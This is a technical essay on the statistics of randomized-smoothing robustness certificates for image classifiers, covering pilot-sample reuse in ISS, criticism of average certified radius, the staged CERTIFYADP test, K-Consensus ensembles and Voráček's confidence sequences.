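The certificate has to meet a stricter standard than the decline limit because users rely on its error rate of α. The Clopper-Pearson bound provides that rate only if the number of samples is fixed in advance, but in ISS the pilot batch determines the number. Algorithm 2 in Chen and colleagues' paper then includes the pilot samples in the final count and applies the ordinary bound as if the total had been fixed from the start. This objection is to the printed algorithm and may not apply to the official implementation on GitHub.

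A small example shows why this matters. Suppose α is 0.05, the true probability of success is 0.549, and someone draws five samples. If all five are successes, they stop and compute the lower bound from those five. Otherwise they draw five more and compute the bound from all ten.

- Five successes in five trials give a bound of 0.05^(1/5), or 0.5493, which is just above the true probability. This happens with probability 0.549⁵, or 0.0499.
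- After ten trials, nine successes give a bound of 0.606, which is too high, and eight give 0.493, which is not. Ten successes cannot occur here, because the first five would already have ended the sampling. For nine successes, the single failure must be among the first five trials. The probability of this is 5 × 0.549⁹ × 0.451, or 0.0102.

In total, the bound exceeds the true probability about 6.0% of the time, more than the 5% that α allows. Each rule is valid by itself, with an error rate of 4.99% for a fixed five samples and 2.29% for a fixed ten. Combining them raises the error rate because the first five samples can produce a bound that is too high in two ways, either alone or as part of the ten.

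The example proves that reusing samples in this way can break the guarantee, but it does not measure the error in ISS, which may be far smaller or absent. In the toy case, the first batch makes up half or all of the final sample, while an ISS pilot batch may be a small part of it. The direction of the effect can also differ. A high count in the first batch ends the sampling in the toy case, but under an absolute limit a high pilot count leads to a larger total, and the additional samples reduce its effect on the estimate. Under a relative limit, inputs with p_A below about 0.9 are closer to the toy case, because a higher pilot count leads to fewer samples. These considerations do not establish that the error rate stays below α for every p_A, which a certificate requires.

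The fix is to use the pilot batch only to choose the class and the number of samples, then draw that many fresh samples and compute the bound from them alone. The size of the second batch is then fixed before its first draw, so the error rate is at most α for each possible pilot result and therefore overall. In the toy case, drawing five fresh samples after five initial successes, and ten otherwise, gives a bound that is too high in about 2.4% of runs.

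The pilot samples then add to the total, because they no longer help to tighten the bound. With 1,000 pilot samples, an input that needs 7,300 samples takes 8,300 in total, or 14% more. For an input that needs 82,000, the increase is 1.2%. These increases are small compared with the reported savings, so the main appeal of ISS does not depend on reusing the pilot samples.

### What the average certified radius rewards

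The advantage of ISS over a uniform budget depends on using the average certified radius as the metric. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using it.

They argue partly from how steeply the radius rises as p_A approaches 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, as much as an input would gain if its p_A rose from 0 to 0.76. Near p_A = 1, a small increase in p_A can add more than a thousand times as much radius as the same increase on a hard input. An input with p_A below one half adds nothing to the average radius, so raising its p_A from 0.1 to 0.45 doesn't change the average.

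A useless classifier can therefore have a high average certified radius. Sun and colleagues consider a data set with two equally frequent classes and σ = 1. One classifier always returns the same class, so it is right on half of the inputs, with p_A = 1. Another is right on every input, with p_A = 0.9. The trivial classifier has the higher average radius with 50 samples per input (0.565 against 0.544), the lower with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the higher again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909). It stays ahead with more than 200 samples. They prove that its average radius can exceed any chosen value if the number of samples is large enough.

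The same bias appears in trained networks. Sun and colleagues found that several training methods designed for randomized smoothing raised p_A on easy inputs and lowered it on hard ones, compared with plain training on noisy images. They then designed a training method to exploit the average radius as a measure. It discards hard images during training, shows the network easy ones more often, and searches for noise that still causes mistakes on the easy ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, this raised the average radius from 0.534 to 0.844, the highest of all the methods they compared, but the share of images the smoothed classifier classified correctly fell from 51.5% to 42.0%. Certified accuracy at a radius of 2.5 did improve, from 2.3% to 16.1%, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made real progress at large radii.

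Their literature survey covers 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Seven of them, including the one by Chen and colleagues, claim the best results so far based on average radius, but do not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

The criticism applies only partly to ISS, because Sun and colleagues are mainly concerned with how networks are trained, whereas a sampling scheme leaves the network unchanged. When two schemes certify the same network, neither can raise the average radius by making the network ignore hard images. If one achieves a higher average for the same amount of computation, it has certified more total radius. But the average still gives most weight to the inputs with the largest radii, and there it partly reflects how many samples were drawn. When all samples for an input agree, its certified radius keeps growing with more sampling, from 3.81σ with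 100,000 samples to about 4.35σ with a million.

Certified accuracy at separate radii would show the difference between the two schemes more clearly. With σ = 1, a uniform budget of 26,000 samples cannot certify a radius above about 3.46, while ISS with a decline limit of 0.05 can reach at least 3.76. At small radii the uniform budget should do slightly better. For example, an input with p_A = 0.6 would typically be certified at 0.23 under the uniform budget, but could drop to 0.19 if ISS used its full allowed decline.

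A different allocation of the same number of samples could give a higher average radius than ISS does. The decline limit in ISS makes the expected loss of radius similar for every input, but the average is highest when one more sample would add the same amount of radius to any input. At the sample sizes in the lookup table for an absolute limit of 0.05, one more sample adds about two and a half times as much radius for an input with p_A = 0.6 as for an input with p_A = 1, so moving some samples from the second input to the first would raise the average.

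To compare models under a fixed budget, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. When budgets vary, they recommend reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with many samples, such as 100,000. A model is better under any budget if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it has a larger share of inputs with p_A above that threshold. ISS is poorly suited to estimating this distribution because its precision varies widely between inputs. For an input with p_A = 0.6, the lower bound is typically 0.024 too low after 4,000 samples and 0.005 too low after 100,000.

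The allocation looks most wasteful when the user needs only a particular radius. Suppose σ is 1 and the application needs a radius of 1. An input with p_A = 0.9999 can be certified at that radius with 40 samples if they all agree, which happens in 99.6% of runs. With an absolute limit of 0.05, ISS would draw at least 65,000 samples, nearly all of them to certify a larger radius than the application needs.

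## Testing a chosen radius in stages

A user who needs only one radius can stop sampling as soon as the samples settle whether that radius can be certified. Horváth and colleagues built their procedure, CERTIFYADP, on this idea. It takes a target radius r and a list of increasing batch sizes, and draws the next batch only if the current one leaves the question open. Their usual list has four stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 noisy samples. With s stages, the procedure for one input runs as follows:

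1. Guess the top class from 100 pilot samples, as in CERTIFY.
2. Draw the first batch of fresh samples and count how many fall in the guessed class.
3. Compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on that class's probability with an allowed error of α/s. If the bound is at least Φ(r/σ), return the class as certified at radius r.
4. Compute an upper bound on the same probability with an allowed error of β/(s − 1). If even this bound is below Φ(r/σ), give up and abstain.
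5. Otherwise set this batch aside, draw the next one and go back to step 3.
6. If the last batch does not certify r, abstain.

In the experiments, α and β are both 0.001. With four stages, each lower bound gets an error allowance of 0.00025 and each of the three upper bounds that matter gets 0.00033.

The table applies these rules to a target radius of σ, which requires p_A to be at least 0.8413. The last column, which holds for any target, gives the largest radius each stage can certify when all its samples agree.

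| Stage | Fresh samples | Certify σ if the share is at least | Give up if the share is at most | Largest radius the stage can certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 96% | 70% | 1.41σ |
| 2 | 1,000 | 88.1% | 80.0% | 2.40σ |
| 3 | 10,000 | 85.4% | 82.9% | 3.15σ |
| 4 | 120,000 | 84.5% | abstain below 84.5% | 3.81σ |

An input with p_A = 0.5 almost always ends at the first stage, after 200 samples including the pilot batch. With p_A = 0.95, the first stage certifies a radius of σ in 44% of runs and the second stage almost always certifies the rest, so the input takes about 760 samples on average. An input with p_A = 0.85 usually goes through all four stages and takes about 115,000 samples on average, more than the 100,100 that CERTIFY uses. No input can take more than 131,200 samples.

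### Why the error rates hold

Suppose the guessed class has a true probability p below Φ(r/σ), too low to support the target radius r. A stage certifies r only if its lower bound reaches Φ(r/σ) and therefore exceeds p. In any single stage, the bound exceeds p with probability at most α/s.

The later stages run only if the earlier ones were inconclusive, but this does not affect the argument. Imagine that someone draws all s batches at the start and computes all s lower bounds. CERTIFYADP uses some of these bounds and ignores the rest, so it can issue a false certificate only if at least one of the s bounds exceeds p. The probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

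s · (α/s) = α.

This is the union bound, also known as the Bonferroni correction. Because the batches are independent, the exact worst-case error probability for four stages is 1 − (1 − 0.00025)⁴, or about 0.0009996, which is only slightly below the bound of 0.001.

The published proof states its first step as the probability that the smoothed classifier is not robust, given that a stage has certified it. But as with CERTIFY, the guarantee covers repeated runs, not an individual certificate.

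All s lower bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α, so a user could also convert the bound from the successful stage into a radius and report that. For example, if the radius being tested is σ and all 100 first-stage samples agree, the user could report a radius of 1.41σ without another forward pass.

The allowance for giving up works the same way. If p is high enough to support r, each upper bound falls below Φ(r/σ) with probability at most β/(s − 1). The procedure can give up early only in the first s − 1 stages, so the probability of wrongly giving up early is at most β. The last stage needs no share of β because the procedure abstains if it can't certify the input there, whatever the upper bound is.

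As a result, β does not limit all missed certificates. An input with p_A = 0.842, just above the threshold for radius σ, still gets no certificate in more than 99% of runs, usually after 131,200 samples. Voráček objects that the procedure always abstains on hard inputs, and calls it only a heuristic. The choice of batch sizes is heuristic, since no theorem shows that they minimise the number of samples, but the union bound controls the false-certificate rate for any list of sizes fixed beforehand.

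### How large the last stage has to be

Dividing α lowers the largest radius that a given number of samples can certify. With 100 samples, it falls from 1.50σ at α = 0.001 to 1.41σ at α/4. Horváth and colleagues enlarge the last stage so that the whole procedure can certify radii as large as CERTIFY can.

If all samples agree, CERTIFY with n samples gives a lower bound of α^(1/n). The last stage, with n_s samples and an allowance of α/s, gives (α/s)^(1/n_s). The second bound is at least as high as the first when

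ln(α/s)/n_s ≥ ln(α)/n.

Multiplying both sides by n_s and dividing by ln(α)/n, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n_s ≥ n · ln(α/s)/ln(α) = n · (1 − log_α(s)).

The logarithm has base α. Since α is below 1 and s is above 1, log_α(s) is negative and the last stage must be larger than n. (The final line of the printed proof has an extra factor of n inside the bracket, but the theorem gives the correct formula.)

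For α = 0.001, s = 4 and n = 100,000, the formula requires 120,069 samples. Horváth and colleagues used 120,000, which lowers the largest possible radius by about 0.0001σ. Two stages require 110,035 samples, three require 115,905 and five require 123,300. The requirement grows slowly with s because the formula depends on s only through its logarithm.

The formula preserves the largest certifiable radius but loses a little precision at moderate p_A. To certify a radius of σ, CERTIFY needs 84.49% of its 100,000 samples in the top class, while the last stage needs 84.50% of its 120,000. Using about 127,000 samples in the last stage would close this gap. Very few inputs fall between the two thresholds, and the certified accuracies in the experiments hardly differ from those of CERTIFY.

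### What a twentyfold saving consists of

One of the published savings can be recalculated from the share of inputs that ended at each stage. Horváth and colleagues trained a ResNet110, a 110-layer image classifier, on noisy images in the ordinary way and tested it on 500 CIFAR-10 images with r = σ = 0.25. Each total in the next table includes the 100 pilot samples.

| Stage at which the input ended | Share of inputs | Samples per input | Contribution to the mean |
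|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% | 200 | 151 |
| 2 | 16.0% | 1,200 | 192 |
| 3 | 5.6% | 11,200 | 627 |
| 4 | 3.0% | 131,200 | 3,936 |
| All | 100% | | 4,906 |

CERTIFY takes 100,100 samples per input, while the staged procedure took 4,906 on average, the 20.4-fold reduction that Horváth and colleagues report. The running time for the 500 images on one graphics card fell by a factor of 21.2, from 4.12 hours to about 12 minutes. Both procedures correctly classified and certified 60.0% of the images.

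The first 100 test samples were enough to certify 53.6% of the images and to give up on another 21.8%. (The printed column labels give these shares the other way round. In that case the procedure would have certified only 34.8% of the images over all stages, which is impossible with a certified accuracy of 60.0%.)

The 15 images (3%) that reached the last stage account for 80% of the samples, and each additional one would raise the mean by 240 samples. In a different set of 500 images, the number reaching that stage can be expected to vary by about four, so the reduction could be anywhere between 17-fold and 25-fold.

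The number of samples needed also depends on the network. When Voráček ran the same four-stage procedure on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and r = 0.5, it took 1,976 samples per image on average. After he retrained the same type of network with the same settings, it took 4,150. At r = 1.25, retraining lowered the mean from 3,593 to 2,266. A reduction factor measured on one network is therefore a rough guide for another, even at the same radius and noise level.

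### How the saving depends on the radius and the stages

Horváth and colleagues repeated the test with different batch sizes, a second target radius and a second network. For the second network they used consistency training, which penalises a network for giving different outputs on noisy copies of the same image. The table gives the factor by which each list reduced the number of samples at σ = 0.25.

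| Batch sizes | Ordinary training, r = 0.25 | Consistency training, r = 0.25 | Ordinary training, r = 0.75 | Consistency training, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100; 110,000 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 1,000; 110,000 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10,000; 110,000 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 1,000; 10,000; 116,000 | 17.0 | 27.4 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| 100; 1,000; 10,000; 120,000 | 20.4 | 33.9 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
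| 100; 800; 6,400; 24,000; 123,000 | 24.3 | 35.3 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| 30,000; 60,000; 90,000; 120,000 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Certified accuracy varied by at most one percentage point between the lists, so the best result for a single network in these tests is about 35-fold, with five stages. The paper's text instead highlights the 34-fold result with four stages.

Steeply increasing sizes work well because the early batches are small compared with the last one. An input that goes through all four of the usual stages uses only 11,200 of its 131,200 samples before the last stage. With only two stages, of 100 and 110,000 samples, a quarter of the images on the ordinary network go straight from the smallest batch to the largest. With the evenly spaced list, every image takes at least 30,100 samples, which limits the reduction to at most 3.3-fold.

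At r = 0.75, which is 3σ, the saving shrinks to between five- and sixfold for the usual list. The threshold on p_A is 0.9987. The first two stages can certify at most 1.41σ and 2.40σ respectively, short of the target, so they can only discard inputs that clearly fail. Every certified input takes at least 11,200 samples, even if its true p_A is 1.

This also explains why consistency training increases the saving at the small radius but reduces it at the large one. At 0.25, fewer images are close to the threshold with the consistency-trained network. At 0.75, more images can pass, and those images need at least three stages. With the usual list, testing ended at the first stage for 48.8% of the images on the ordinary network but only 32.4% on the consistency-trained one.

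A list designed for the target radius can recover some of the loss. With five stages, each lower bound has an allowance of 0.0002, and certifying 3σ takes at least 6,306 samples. A stage of 6,400 samples is just large enough, if every sample agrees. For the consistency-trained network, this stage certified 41% of the images. Each of them took 7,400 samples instead of the 11,200 it would have needed under the usual list.

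The ceilings also matter on ImageNet. For a classifier that combines three consistency-trained networks, the usual four stages reduced the number of samples 43-fold at a radius of 2σ with σ = 0.25, where the second stage can certify. At 3.5σ with σ = 1, only the last stage can certify. That stage handled 24% of the images, and the reduction was 3.1-fold.

A large reduction can also occur because many images fail certification early. Horváth and colleagues tested an ensemble of ten ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10 at r = 2 and σ = 1, and reported a 33-fold reduction. The first stage cannot certify a radius of 2σ, so the procedure abstained on all of the 78.4% of images that stopped there. Only 11.2% of the images were classified correctly and certified. A reduction factor is therefore hard to interpret without the certified accuracy.

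CERTIFYADP also needs a separate run for each target radius, whereas one run of CERTIFY gives certified accuracy at all of them. For the best CIFAR-10 classifier in the paper at σ = 0.25, separate tests at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 took about 1,800, 5,500 and 17,600 samples per image. Together, these tests used about a quarter of the samples in one CERTIFY run, but testing enough radii to plot a finely spaced accuracy curve would eliminate this saving.

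### The 55-fold headline

The reduction of up to 55-fold reported in the paper's abstract comes from an ensemble, a base classifier that combines several networks.

The ensemble consists of ten consistency-trained ResNet110 networks that differ only in the random seed used for training. For each noisy sample, it averages the ten networks' class scores and returns the class with the highest average. This reduces the random variation in the margin by which the top class leads another class. If the variation in one network's margin has a correlation of ζ (zeta) with that in another's, averaging k networks multiplies the variance by

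(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k,

which approaches ζ as k grows. The noisy copies then agree with each other more often. For an image that the networks usually get right, p_A rises, and fewer images end up near the threshold where sampling is expensive.

An ensemble can be a better use of computation than more samples. On CIFAR-10, at σ = 0.5 with ordinary training, an ensemble of ten networks reached an average certified radius of 0.648 with 100,000 samples. A single network reached 0.535 with 100,000 samples and 0.552 with a million, which takes as many forward passes as the ensemble. The ensemble raises p_A, while extra samples only bring the lower bound closer to it.

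For the ensemble at r = σ = 0.25, 84.8% of the images finished in the first stage, 10.2% in the second, 4.2% in the third and 0.8% in the fourth. The same calculation as before gives a mean of 1,812 samples per image, 55.2 times fewer than the same ensemble uses under CERTIFY. But each sample requires up to ten forward passes, compared with one for a single model.

CERTIFY took 41.2 hours for the ensemble, and the 67-fold reduction in running time shortens this to about 37 minutes, well below the 4.12 hours that CERTIFY took for one network. However, one consistency-trained network with the staged procedure took only about 7 minutes. The ensemble therefore took about five times as long as that network, but its certified accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 66.0%.

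### What K-Consensus adds

The difference between a 55-fold reduction in samples and a 67-fold reduction in time comes mostly from K-Consensus aggregation, a shortcut that Horváth and colleagues designed for ensembles. They rank the networks by their accuracy on noisy images that are not part of the test, then run the best K on each noisy sample. If these all choose the same class, the ensemble returns it and skips the remaining networks. Otherwise it runs the rest and averages the scores of all the networks.

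The stages reduce the number of samples, and the shortcut reduces the number of networks that run on some of them. If K is half the ensemble size and a share c of the samples end early, the work per sample falls by a factor of 1/(1 − c/2), which is at most 2. In the headline test, with K = 5 of ten networks, 39.3% of the samples ended early, which gives a factor of about 1.24. The reported ratio of time to samples, 67.2 to 55.2, is 1.22.

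Even this gain is somewhat uncertain. Without K-Consensus, the same ensemble reduced samples 66.7-fold and time 67.9-fold, so the two versions were about equally fast. Three of the 500 images (0.6%) reached the last stage without K-Consensus and four (0.8%) with it. That one extra image accounts for most of the gap between 55-fold and 67-fold.

The shortcut helps more at large radii. At r = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, it left the reduction in samples at 5.7-fold but raised the reduction in time from 5.8-fold to 10.1-fold. Most samples at this radius go to images with p_A near 1, on which the first five networks nearly always agree. At r = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, 97.5% of the samples ended early and the gain was 1.9-fold, close to the limit.

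With K = 5, the ensemble's average certified radius was 0.583, the same as when all ten networks always ran. With K = 2, the average fell to 0.576, and K-Consensus alone made CERTIFY 3.3 times as fast.

The certificate still holds with K-Consensus because the smoothing theorem allows any base classifier, including one that sometimes skips networks. But it covers that classifier rather than the full ensemble. The first five networks can agree on a different class from the one that averaging all ten would give, so a system that relies on these certificates has to use the same ranking and the same K when it classifies inputs.

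### Pooling the samples would also be valid

CERTIFYADP computes each bound from only the latest batch of test samples. The union bound would also allow it to use all test samples drawn so far, with the same error rate.

The batch sizes are fixed in advance, and so are their running totals. Under the usual list, the totals are 100, 1,100, 11,100 and 131,100. A Clopper-Pearson bound computed from the first 1,100 samples is an ordinary bound for a fixed number of trials, so it exceeds p with probability at most α/4. The same holds for the other totals. The four bounds are not independent, because they share samples, but the probability that at least one of them exceeds p is still at most the sum of their individual probabilities, and so at most α. Earlier results affect whether the procedure computes the next bound, but not how many samples that bound uses.

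Voráček's proof for a schedule that doubles the total each time uses the same argument. But in Chen and colleagues' scheme, the pilot count determines the final total, so this argument doesn't justify using the ordinary bound on the pooled count. The 100 pilot samples in CERTIFYADP must also stay out of the pool, as they do in CERTIFY.

Pooling samples across stages would save little with the usual sizes. The procedure would draw batches of 100, 900, 9,000 and 110,000 to reach totals of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000. If the same share of images stopped at each stage as in the twentyfold example, the mean per image would fall from 4,906 to about 4,500 samples, an 8% saving. The maximum for one image would fall from 131,200 to 120,100.

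Pooling samples across stages saves much more when the stages lie close together. An input that goes through stages of 30,000, 60,000, 90,000 and 120,000 samples uses 300,000 test samples if each stage draws fresh ones, but only 120,000, drawn in batches of 30,000, if the stages pool them. Extra checks then need no samples of their own, but dividing α equally among more checks still makes each one stricter. Voráček criticizes CERTIFYADP for this, and the confidence sequences he proposes instead needed fewer samples on average at every radius he tested.

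## Confidence sequences that divide the error budget

CERTIFYADP can stop only at the few sample counts on its list, and it abstains if the last stage is inconclusive. Voráček proposes a more flexible test, motivated by two problems with a fixed budget. The first is that it can waste samples. Suppose the target radius is σ and at most three of the first ten noisy samples return the guessed class. If p_A were at the threshold of 0.8413, a count that low would occur with probability about 0.0002. The input is therefore almost certainly not certifiable at σ, and the other 99,990 samples are wasted.

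The second failure occurs when 100,000 samples are too few. The user could draw more, but the first test has already used the whole error allowance α, leaving none for another test.

### Why a failed certification cannot simply be rerun

Suppose an input's true p_A is just below the threshold for the target radius, so that any certificate at that radius is false. One run of CERTIFY issues such a certificate with probability at most α = 0.001. If the user reruns CERTIFY after each failure with fresh samples and the same α, the probability of a false certificate can rise to about 0.2% after two attempts, about 1% after ten, and over 50% after 693.

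Keeping the old samples doesn't solve the problem. If the user adds 100,000 new samples to the first 100,000 and recomputes the bound from all of them, the error probability over the two tests is about 0.0018. This is slightly lower than with fresh samples because the two tests share data, but it still grows with every extension. If sampling never ends, the observed share will eventually differ from p_A by more than any fixed number of standard errors, by the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical result on running averages. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) concludes that a bound designed for one sample size cannot simply be extended to all sample sizes.

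The same problem occurs in A/B tests, the online experiments companies use to compare versions of a product. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, note that people often monitor these tests continuously with methods that assume a sample size fixed in advance, which substantially increases the rate of false findings.

A second test is valid if the user has reserved part of α for it in advance. A confidence sequence extends this to an unlimited number of tests.

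### One guarantee for all sample sizes

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals I₁, I₂, I₃ and so on, one after each sample, such that

P(p lies in I_t for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α.

An ordinary confidence interval guarantees only that p lies in I_t with probability at least 1 − α at one value of t chosen in advance. Suppose α is 0.05 and someone repeats an experiment many times. Ordinary intervals may miss p in 5% of the repetitions at 100 samples and in a different 5% at 1,000 samples. A confidence sequence misses p at one or more sample sizes in at most 5% of the repetitions.

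The user can therefore stop sampling at any time, for any reason. Howard and colleagues trace the idea to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967 and prove that the definition is equivalent to requiring coverage of at least 1 − α under every stopping rule.

Because all the intervals hold at once, the procedure can keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound so far. To test a target radius r, it certifies the input once the lower bound reaches Φ(r/σ) and stops without certifying once the upper bound falls below Φ(r/σ). Otherwise it keeps sampling. The lower bounds can have a total error allowance of α, and the upper bounds can have a total of β. Unlike in CERTIFYADP, β then limits the missed-certificate rate for every input whose p_A is above Φ(r/σ), as long as sampling can continue.

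Sampling would almost never finish for an input exactly on the threshold, so a practical system still needs a maximum number of samples, at which it abstains. The maximum does not affect the false-certificate rate, and the user can raise it later and continue from the existing samples.

### Spending the allowance at powers of two

Voráček builds one such sequence from ordinary binomial bounds. The procedure computes new bounds only when the total number of samples reaches a power of two. At check k, with t = 2^k samples, each bound gets an error allowance of

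α_k = α/(k(k + 1)).

The allowances are α/2 at two samples, α/6 at four, α/12 at eight, and so on. To see that they add up to α, write each fraction as a difference:

1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1).

In the sum over the first K checks, every term except the first and the last cancels, leaving 1 − 1/(K + 1). After K checks, the procedure has used α · K/(K + 1) and has α/(K + 1) left. The total used approaches α but never exceeds it, however long sampling continues.

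As with pooled stages, the sample counts are fixed in advance, so by the union bound the probability that any lower bound is too high is at most the sum of the allowances, α. The same argument covers the upper bounds. Only one kind of wrong decision is possible for a given input, so each side can use the full α. For a two-sided interval with a total error of α, each side must use α/2.

The table shows some of the checks for a target radius of σ and α = 0.001, using the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound.

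| Samples | Check k | Error allowance | Allowance left afterwards | Certify σ if the share is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | α/42 | α/7 | 100% |
| 128 | 7 | α/56 | α/8 | 96.9% |
| 256 | 8 | α/72 | α/9 | 93.4% |
| 1,024 | 10 | α/110 | α/11 | 89.0% |
| 16,384 | 14 | α/210 | α/15 | 85.4% |
| 131,072 | 17 | α/306 | α/18 | 84.6% |

(The printed pseudocode starts one check earlier, at a single sample, which makes the allowance at 1,024 samples α/132.)

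At 1,024 samples, the allowance of α/110 is much stricter than the α/4 for each stage of a four-stage test. Reaching the same precision takes about 50% more samples, and the share of samples that must return the top class to certify a radius of σ is 89.0% instead of 88.1%. The sequence makes up for this by checking more often and keeping all its samples. An input with p_A = 0.95 takes about 350 samples on average, including 100 pilot samples, compared with about 760 in CERTIFYADP. With p_A = 0.85, the average is roughly 50,000 instead of 115,000.

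The sequence can eventually certify even an input at 0.842, on which CERTIFYADP almost always abstains, but this usually takes four to seventeen million samples. Few users would draw that many, so the ability to continue sampling matters most for inputs somewhat further from the threshold.

### How fast the intervals narrow

The width of a binomial interval from t samples with an allowance of α_k is at most of order √(log(1/α_k)/t). For the schedule above,

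log(1/α_k) = log(1/α) + log(k(k + 1)).

Since k is the base-2 logarithm of t, the second term grows like the logarithm of a logarithm. Between two checks, the latest interval comes from more than half of the current samples, so it is wider than a new one by a factor of about √2 at most. The width at any time is therefore of order

√((log(1/α) + log log t)/t).

The additional term, log(k(k + 1)), grows very slowly. It is 4.7 at 1,024 samples and 6.8 at about a billion (using natural logarithms), while log(1/α) is 6.9 for α = 0.001. The sequence's interval is about 1.4 times as wide as an interval for one fixed sample size at 1,024 samples, and 1.5 times as wide at 131,072.

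Checking after every sample spreads α over far more tests than checking only at powers of two. One schedule gives the test after t samples an allowance of α/(t(t + 1)), and these allowances also sum to α. At 1,024 samples the allowance is less than a millionth of α. The interval's width now contains log t instead of log log t, so the same precision takes more samples than with the powers of two, about twice as many at 1,024 samples and 2.7 times as many at 131,072.

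No steadily shrinking schedule can avoid this. To match the narrower width, the allowance at every t would have to be about α/log t, which sums to infinity over all t. Even α/t sums to infinity. Voráček's schedule avoids the problem by giving most sample counts no allowance and reusing the previous interval at those counts.

The law of the iterated logarithm also shows that no confidence sequence can have a better rate. It states that the running share keeps returning to a distance of about

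√(2p(1 − p) · log log t/t)

from the true p, however large t becomes. As *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains, a sequence whose width shrank faster than this would eventually exclude the true value. The union-bound sequence therefore has the optimal rate up to a constant factor.

At the sample sizes people use, such a constant can matter more than the rate. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) calls the log log rate mostly of theoretical interest, because bounds that achieve it tend to be looser at practical sample sizes. All valid sequences share the same total error probability, so one that is tighter for very large samples has to be looser for small ones. The union-bound sequence is therefore optimal in its rate but may not need the fewest samples between 100 and 100,000.

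### Choosing when to check

In his experiments, Voráček multiplied the number of samples by 1.1 between checks instead of doubling it. The kth check gets an allowance of 5α/((k + 4)(k + 5)), and these allowances again sum to α.

A smaller growth factor shortens the wait for the next check but makes every check stricter. With a factor of 2, an input that narrowly misses one check has to wait until its sample count has doubled, whereas with 1.1 it waits for only 10% more samples. But with 1.1 the procedure has made about 73 checks by the time it reaches 1,024 samples, so the allowance there is about α/1,200 instead of α/110, and the same precision takes about 25% more samples. The smaller factor still needs fewer samples in the worst case, because 1.25 times 1.1 is well below 2.

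Voráček reports that the method is not sensitive to these settings. He says a growth factor near 1 and slowly shrinking allowances do better asymptotically, while larger values of both settings do better with few samples.

His standard schedule also uses much of the allowance on checks that cannot certify an input. With checks at powers of two and a target radius of σ, certification takes at least 64 samples, but the five checks before that use up five sixths of α. Because the target is known in advance, the lower bounds could start at 64 samples with an allowance of α/2. At 1,024 samples they would then have α/30 instead of α/110, which reduces the number of samples needed for the same precision by about 13%. Early checks are more useful for the upper bounds, because eight failures in eight samples are already enough to give up.

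Voráček objects to the even split in CERTIFYADP because a test with few stages has large gaps between them, while a test with many stages has to divide α too finely. The second objection is weak when the maximum number of samples is known. Dividing α evenly over the 17 powers of two up to 131,072 gives every check α/17, which is more than the decreasing schedule gives any check from 16 samples onwards. At 1,024 samples, the even split needs about 19% fewer samples for the same precision. The decreasing schedule, however, lets the user continue past the planned maximum.

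#### Earlier versions of the idea

Voráček names Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008), in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*, as the direct predecessor of his method. They wanted to estimate an average to within a chosen relative error, using as few samples as possible. They gave each test an error allowance from a series that sums to the permitted total, and spaced the tests geometrically. This reduced an extra logarithmic term in the required number of samples to the logarithm of a logarithm. Their default growth factor was also 1.1.

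Mnih and colleagues also compared their rule with a three-step procedure by Dagum and colleagues that has a better theoretical guarantee. Their own rule often needed fewer samples on simulated data. They attribute this to their rule using every sample to decide when to stop, while Dagum's procedure uses some for intermediate estimates.

Howard and colleagues developed a related construction called stitching. It divides time into periods that grow geometrically and gives each period a share of α. Within each period, a single straight line limits how far the running sum may stray, and the limit holds at every sample. A smooth curve drawn over these lines gives a closed formula for the whole boundary. Longer periods divide α into fewer shares, but a straight line fits the ideal curved boundary less well over them.

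Voráček says stitched intervals are generally shorter than his by a small constant factor but harder to analyse. Whether they are shorter depends on the version. The simplest stitched formula does not account for outcomes varying less when p is near 1. If 95% of 1,024 samples return the top class, a one-sided version of that formula puts the lower bound about 0.076 below the observed share, compared with about 0.035 for the union-bound sequence with powers of two. Howard and colleagues recommend their closed formula only where simplicity is vital, and give numerical methods for tighter bounds.

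### Dividing the allowance between two classes

Part of the error allowance can also be used for a separate bound on the runner-up's probability, p_B. When the remaining probability is spread over several classes, this bound can make it possible to certify inputs with p_A below one half, where CERTIFY abstains, and can increase the radius for others. For p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the radius rises from 0.25σ to 0.77σ.

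The drawback is a stricter bound on p_A. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) points out that the separate bound can help only if the lower bound on p_A and the upper bound on p_B sum to less than 1. Otherwise, dividing α only makes the radius slightly smaller. This loss is usually tiny. With 100,000 samples, p_A = 0.95 and a single rival, halving α reduces the radius by about 0.001σ.

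In Voráček's CIFAR-10 comparison, the separate bound raised the average certified radius by 22%, and how he divided α between the two bounds made no significant difference. The gain in radius should be smaller at low noise levels, where p_A is more often close to 1 and little probability remains for the other classes.

#### Which class is the runner-up?

The samples can't show for certain which class is the true runner-up. A cautious solution is to bound the probability of every class and divide α by the number of classes. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* does this, and its multi-class certificate was better than the usual one in most of its experiments. But with more classes, each bound gets a smaller share of α and needs more samples to stay equally precise. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, each bound gets α/1,000 and needs about twice as many samples as it would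 with α/2.

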